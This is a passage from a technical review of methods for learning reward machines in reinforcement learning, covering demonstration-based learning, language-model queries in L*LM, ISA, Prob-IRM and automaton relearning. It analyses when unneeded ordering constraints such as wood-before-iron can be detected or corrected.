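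A learner that sees demonstrations instead of the full policy must estimate the policy's probabilities, which is difficult for rare choices. In the corridor with the 7- and 13-step routes, the free-order demonstrator takes the wood-first route once in 404 demonstrations, so an observer would need about 1,200 demonstrations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Moving the wood and the factory two cells further away lengthens the detour from six steps to ten, and the wood-first route then appears about once in 22,000 demonstrations. The full policy still distinguishes the two machines in that case, but hardly any realistic set of demonstrations would.

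### Choosing which histories to compare

If most histories add nothing, a learner can save effort by choosing the useful ones. Shehab and colleagues begin with short histories, collect the machines that fit them, and look for a pair of longer histories that half of these machines put in the same state and half put in different states. The program then looks up how the expert would act after each history. If the expert's actions differ, the program discards every machine that put the two histories in the same state.

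They tested this on the patrol task, where the learner also had to work out which cells belonged to which room. After histories of length 6, 1,152 candidate machines remained. The method then made up to 250 queries at each further step in depth, using a sample of 200 candidates to choose them. It found the correct machine by depth 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. With random queries, an average of 378 candidates remained. The method needed 0.15 gigabytes for its pairs of contradictory histories, while an exhaustive search needed almost 25 gigabytes at depth 9.

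On a pick-up and drop-off task, all 15 trials using 100 sampled candidates succeeded by depth 12, while random queries had made no useful progress by depth 20.

The queries require the expert's choices after histories that the program selects, which a fixed set of demonstrations doesn't provide. In the corridor, the learner could place the agent beside the wood with no iron in hand and observe what the expert does after collecting the wood. If the expert then fetches the iron and finishes the bridge, this shows that either order is allowed, with no need to wait for a one-in-404 event.

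However, all the queries concern a single environment, so they can't distinguish policy-equivalent machines. Where the iron blocks the way to the wood, there is no wood-first history to query. Only a different layout, like those Sobti and colleagues designed to test suspected rules, or information from outside the demonstrations can show whether the order is required or just convenient.

### A sentence of instruction

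The person who sets the task could say that the order doesn't matter. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, combined DISS with a language model given a description of the task. The learner queries the model about whether a particular sequence of events is acceptable, and the model must answer yes, no or unsure. In the researchers' early trials, having the model write an automaton instead gave seemingly random results.

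To choose a question, the learner finds two small automata that fit the labels so far and picks a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. The answer becomes a new label unless it is "unsure". DISS supplies other labels from the demonstrations as usual.

Suppose the description of the bridge task is "collect wood and iron in either order, then use the factory", and the only demonstration collects iron first. A "yes" to "wood, iron, factory" rules out every automaton that requires iron first. The learner also needs eight "no" answers, for the empty trace and for the sequences "wood", "iron", "wood, iron", "factory", "wood, factory", "iron, factory" and "iron, iron, factory". Together with the demonstration, these nine answers rule out every automaton with fewer than five states, the size of the correct one. The preference for small automata can then no longer lead the learner to a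 fixed order, and its negative examples come from the task description instead of guesses about the demonstrator.

The published experiment used the charging-station grid, two demonstrations and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a weak model by current standards. Without asking the model questions, the search didn't find an automaton as good as the true one within its limit. With up to 32 questions per round, it often did. Many runs found the exact automaton, and others found one that was almost indistinguishable from it in that grid.

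The demonstrations still mattered, because even when the description included all three rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of DISS to find a good automaton. When the researchers left out the drying rule, the learner could usually recover it from the detour to the carpet. Here the demonstrations supplied a needed order that the text had omitted, which is the reverse of the bridge example. The experiment has no case where the text removes an order that the demonstrations only happened to share.

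Letting the model answer "unsure" clearly improved the results. When it had to choose between yes and no, it sometimes reasoned that the answer was uncertain and then made one up, which could add an unjustified feature to the automaton. An instruction that doesn't mention order can lead to this kind of guess. "Collect wood and iron" has to name one material first, just as the agent in a demonstration has to collect one first, and a model could mistake the word order for a required order of events.

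An explicit rule about order can still be ambiguous. The researchers gave the model the rule that if the robot visits water, it must visit a drying tile before a charger. In a published exchange, the learner queried the model about a robot that charges first and then enters the water. The model answered yes, after checking only that the sequence included a charger. That answer fits the purpose of the rule, since the robot was dry when it charged. But a literal reader could answer no, because the robot visited water and never dried off before charging.

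## Reward machines learned while the agent trains

An agent can also learn its reward machine from its own episodes instead of demonstrations. Many of these episodes fail, which gives the learner the negative examples that successful demonstrations lack. But if the current machine has an unneeded ordering constraint, the agent learns to follow it and rarely produces the traces that would contradict it.

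### Relearning after a contradiction

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2021) introduces ISA, a method that alternates between training a policy and learning an automaton. ISA relies on the environment to signal when an episode has ended and whether the agent has completed the task.

ISA starts with a machine that has no transitions. After every step, the program compares the machine's state with the environment's report. The two conflict in any of these cases:

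- The environment reports success, but the machine is not in its accepting state.
- The environment reports a dead end, such as a broken decoration in OfficeWorld, but the machine is not in its rejecting state.
- The episode is still going, but the machine is in its accepting or rejecting state.

When a conflict occurs, the program adds the trace to its examples and searches for a machine that classifies all of them correctly. If no machine with the current number of states works, it adds a state and searches again, so it always returns a machine with as few states as possible. Training then continues with the new machine. ISA waits for the agent's first success before it learns any machine, to avoid wasted searches.

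Suppose the agent's first success in the bridge task is "wood, iron, factory". The first machine might accept any visit to the factory. The agent then goes straight there, the environment doesn't report success, and "factory" becomes an example of an unfinished trace. After a few corrections like this, the learner arrives at the four-state wood-first machine. It keeps that machine until the agent happens to build a bridge by collecting iron first. The environment then reports success while the machine is still in the state that requires iron, so the learner has to find a machine that accepts both traces. With enough unfinished traces among the examples, the smallest machine that fits them all is the five-state either-order machine.

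In the bridge experiment, ISA learned its final machine from an average of 15.5 traces (3.0 successful and 12.5 unfinished), and the searches took 1.7 seconds in total. The environment supplied the same kind of yes-or-no answers as the language model in L\*LM, but the agent had to encounter each trace itself.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that relearning happens only finitely many times. Each new machine fits every trace that contradicted an earlier one, so a contradicted machine is never learned again, and there are only finitely many machines to try. The last machine may still be wrong, because relearning also stops if the agent never produces a trace that contradicts it.

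### How many successes the learner used

ISA's Craft World experiments used 100 random grids and 20 runs per task. The table compares the number of orders each task allows with the average number of successful traces used to learn the final machine.

| Task | Valid orders | States for one fixed order | States in the correct machine | Successful traces used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| make a stick | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
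| build a bridge | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| get gold | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2.2 |
| make an axe | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3.3 |
| get a gem | 3 | 6 | 8 | 1.2 |

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues observe that the number of successful traces roughly equals the number of paths to the accepting state. The gem task is an exception, since it allows three orders but the runs in the table used an average of 1.2 successful traces, which means that most used only one.

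Those runs can't have ended with the correct machine. A six-state machine for one fixed order fits a successful trace in that order and any number of unfinished traces, because it never accepts before the task is done. ISA returns the smallest machine that fits, so with one successful trace the machine has at most six states, while the correct one needs eight. The learned machines most likely rejected at least one valid order.

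This average leaves out nine of the 20 runs, in which a search exceeded its two-hour limit. Some of those runs may have found a second order and then failed to find the larger machine it required, so the table doesn't show how often the agents encountered only one order. The search is much harder when events can come in more than one order. In WaterWorld, where the agent touches moving coloured balls, ISA spent 3.7 seconds learning "red, green, blue" in that order. When blue could come at any point, it needed 129.5 seconds.

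The gem runs that finished earned about as much reward as agents with a hand-written machine. But the reward was 1 for finishing the task within 250 steps, however long the route, and every grid had five places to collect each material, so an agent restricted to one order could still finish in time. The reward curves are evidence that the learned machines were good enough to complete the task, but not that they accepted every valid order.

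### How a machine narrows its own evidence

A machine that accepts too much is usually easy to correct. If it accepts a bridge without wood, the agent learns to skip the wood, and the error shows on the next visit to the factory, when the environment gives no reward. A machine that accepts only wood before iron is harder to correct, because the agent learns to collect the wood first and succeeds with iron first only by accident.

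Such accidents can be rare, as in the corridor with iron at cell −1, wood at 3 and the factory at 5. Suppose the iron replenishes itself and the agent starts at cell 0 with a forgiving wood-first machine. Its best policy is to walk to the wood, go back for the iron and then head for the factory. ISA's agents chose a random action one time in ten, so in a corridor they would step the wrong way one time in twenty.

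To contradict the machine, the agent must wander onto the iron before it reaches the wood, which happens with probability 0.053. It must then wander from the wood to the factory before it returns to the iron, which happens with probability 0.0028. Both happen in about one episode in 6,900. An agent that moved at random, with no time limit, would produce a contradiction in half its episodes.

| Share of random actions | Episodes that contradict the wood-first machine |
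|---|---|
| all | 1 in 2 |
| 10% | 1 in 6,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 7.9 million |

ISA's grid-world agents trained for 10,000 episodes. Over that many episodes in this corridor, the chance of at least one contradiction would be 77% if 10% of actions were random, and about one in 800 if 1% were.

A strict wood-first machine would be easier to correct. In about one episode in 19, it would enter its rejecting state as soon as the agent touched the iron, while the environment still reported an unfinished episode. But ISA omits the rejecting state when a task has no dead ends, so its machine for the bridge task is forgiving, and the mistake appears only when the agent reaches the factory.

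Varying the layout can expose the constraint without any random actions. Suppose the iron is at cell 1, the factory at 3 and the wood at 5. An agent with the wood-first machine picks up iron on its way to the wood, then turns back for more iron and walks over the factory with both materials. In the first episode, the environment reports success, which contradicts the machine. ISA trains on 50 or 100 random grids in turn, so there is a good chance that some have such layouts.

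Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had another reason to use many grids. In a grid where the agent can't reach the office without passing the coffee machine, the smallest automaton for "coffee, then office" leaves out the coffee step. Every trace from that grid fits this automaton, but it would be wrong in any grid where the agent could go straight to the office.

### When a rare order looks like noise

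ISA assumes that the agent detects events perfectly. Parac and colleagues drop this assumption in Prob-IRM, which learns from noisy sensors. Even a sensor that is right 99% of the time can mislead the agent about rare events. If two of 108 cells have a coffee machine, only 65% of the sensor's coffee machine detections are correct.

Prob-IRM keeps a probability for each state the reward machine might be in. The reward for a step is the rise in the probability of the accepting state minus the rise in the probability of the rejecting state. To learn a machine, Prob-IRM samples ten possible versions of each noisy trace and gives each distinct version a penalty. The best machine minimizes the length of its rules plus the penalties of the examples it misclassifies.

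Prob-IRM can therefore lose a valid order. In ISA, a single iron-first success is enough to preserve that order, because every later machine has to accept it. In Prob-IRM, a rare success might be a sensor error, so it gets a low penalty and the learner can ignore it to keep the machine simple. The penalties add up to 3,200 by default, so if successful, failed and unfinished traces each get a third, the successful ones share about 1,067. The program discards examples with a penalty below 2, so an order that makes up less than about one in 530 of the successful examples never reaches the learner.

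A new order may also be too rare to trigger relearning. For each episode, the program computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine gives to the outcome the environment reported. It relearns the machine when the average error since the last relearning exceeds 0.6. If the machine gives success a probability of 1% and the environment reports success, the error is 4.6. About 13% of episodes would need this error to trigger relearning if the others had none, so an alternative order that appeared in 5% of episodes would not be enough.

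In the experiments, varying this threshold from 0 to 2 made little difference to performance on the task of bringing coffee and mail to the office. The program replaces a machine only with one that scores better on the examples, so extra relearning does little harm.

### Examples generated from the current machine

Parać and colleagues recognise that the agent's traces become less varied once its policy follows a machine. They warn that the agent may collect successful traces along only one path and miss the failed and unfinished traces needed to learn intermediate states and alternative paths. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version of the method on grid worlds. That version learned only from the agent's own traces. The new version adds examples generated from the current machine.

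The program lists every path from the start to the accepting or rejecting state. It then takes every subsequence of each path, which can omit events but not reorder them, and labels each one using the current machine. These examples count a quarter as much as real ones.

The wood-first machine has one path, so it generates "wood, iron, factory" as a success and six shorter traces, such as "iron, factory", as unfinished. The either-order machine has a second path, so it also generates "iron, wood, factory" as a success. Generated examples can therefore preserve an order the machine already accepts, even after the agent has stopped using it. They can't reveal a new order, because no subsequence of "wood, iron, factory" puts iron before wood.

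These examples can also make a mistake harder to correct. All seven examples from the wood-first machine are correct for the bridge task, so none of them directly contradicts an iron-first success. But they add weight to the wood-first success, and because the total penalty is fixed, a rare iron-first success then counts for less.

The danger is greater if the machine requires an unnecessary event. A machine that wrongly requires grass before the wood and iron would generate "wood, iron, factory" and label it unfinished. This false label would count against the agent's real successes. A machine that accepts a bridge without wood would generate a false success. Real traces can outweigh these errors only if the agent produces enough of them.

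In an ablation, Parac and colleagues compared agents with and without generated examples. The task was to touch red, green, blue and cyan balls in that order, using sensors that were 80% accurate. The agents with generated examples learned substantially faster, but the task has only one valid order, so this result doesn't show whether the examples help a learned machine accept every valid order when a task allows several.

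### Settling on one of two valid options

The scoring can exclude the correct machine however many traces the agent collects, as a small example from the same work shows. The agent can complete the task by visiting either A or B. The penalties total 10, and each transition adds 6 to a machine's score, where lower is better. The correct machine has two transitions and scores 12. A machine that accepts only the more common option scores 6 plus the penalty for the other, which is at most 5, so its score is never above 11.

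If the agent keeps alternating between A and B, the program keeps switching between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. Switching requires more evidence over time. The tenth machine takes seven new traces, and the hundredth takes about 500 million. Parac and colleagues conclude that endless switching is unlikely in practice, partly because a trained agent's traces become less varied.

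That stops the switching, but the machine still withholds reward from one of the valid options. The same could happen with two valid orders if accepting the second carries a larger penalty than ignoring it.

The numbers in this example were chosen to produce the failure, and the default total of 3,200 leaves much more room for extra transitions. On the coffee-and-mail task, totals of 100 and 200 produced machines too simple to solve it reliably. Higher totals worked better, but their results varied more between runs.

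### Results against hand-written machines

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with agents that had a correct hand-written machine. In the main experiments, noise affected only the sensor for the first required event, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where it affected both the coffee and mail sensors. They tested sensors that were 100%, 90% and 80% accurate.

| Task | Order | Prob-IRM compared with the hand-written machine |
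|---|---|---|
| coffee, then office | fixed | matched it at every noise level, but learned more slowly |
| coffee and mail, then office | coffee and mail free | comparable at every noise level |
| visit A, B, C and D | fixed | solved it at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% |
| touch red, green, blue | fixed | close at every noise level |
| touch red, then green, and blue at any point | blue free | matched its final reward and speed |
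| touch red, green, blue, cyan | fixed | solved it at every noise level |

ISA did well on most of these tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. In a separate test with 80% accurate sensors, Prob-IRM handled sequences of up to three locations well, started to struggle at four and did much worse at five, because long successful traces without a sensor error became rare.

Two of the six tasks allow more than one order, and Prob-IRM did well on both. But as with ISA, the measure was undiscounted reward, so a slow success counted as much as a quick one. A machine that required coffee before mail could have scored as well as one that accepted either order. A machine can also score higher without being closer to the intended task. When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with learned machines did better than those with the hand-written one, because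 sensor errors were less likely to make the learned machines end an episode early.

### An independent signal of success

Both ISA and Prob-IRM can correct an unnecessary ordering constraint because the environment signals success independently of the machine. Parac and colleagues assume that this signal is always accurate, even when the event sensors are not, and suggest that a human supervisor could provide it. In Prob-IRM, the reward still comes from the machine, so an agent that completes the task in a new order may get no reward for that episode. But Prob-IRM adds the successful episode to its examples, which can change the next machine it learns.

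A less direct signal can also be enough to learn an automaton. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose actions trigger a hidden change in how the environment behaves. In one experiment, a patient's symptoms tend to get worse until the agent has visited gene sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order, after which they tend to improve. The agent learns an automaton that tracks whether this sequence has occurred, even though the reward depends on the symptoms and not on the automaton.

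The program uses the rules that symptoms can rise only before the change and that recovery without medicine can happen only after it. When an observation conflicts with the automaton, the program finds the smallest automaton consistent with all the conflicting episodes so far. It recovered the correct automaton in all 50 runs, after relearning it 2.2 times on average. The agents' final reward was almost the same as that of agents given the sequence from the start.

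Corazza and colleagues also prove a stronger result than ISA's. Their automaton eventually becomes correct for every history that can occur before an episode ends, provided that episodes are long enough, every wrong automaton conflicts with some episode that can occur, and the share of random actions never falls to zero. This can still take a long time. The corridor agent with 1% random actions also never stops exploring, but only one in 7.9 million of its episodes contradicts its machine. In the gene experiment, all the relearning happened in the first 80,000 of 500,000 steps, while the agent was still choosing at least a fifth of its actions at random. The order of the gene sites was also a real requirement of the task, so the experiment doesn't test whether relearning removes an unneeded ordering requirement.

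If the learned machine is the only source of reward, more exploration can't correct it. An agent might build a bridge with the iron first thousands of times, and every episode would look like an ordinary failure. Relearning could make this worse if the program labelled new traces according to the current machine, because it would record each iron-first bridge as unfinished and the next machine would have to reject it.

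If a machine is learned from demonstrations, no new trace can show that one of its constraints is unneeded unless someone adds a separate check. The same is true of a machine that an engineer learns with ISA in a simulator and then uses where nothing reports success.

The check for success must also not require an unnecessary order. If it were based on the fixed-order Craft World sketches, it would not count bridges built in the other order, and ISA would learn the unneeded constraint. A check that tests only for a finished bridge would accept both orders.
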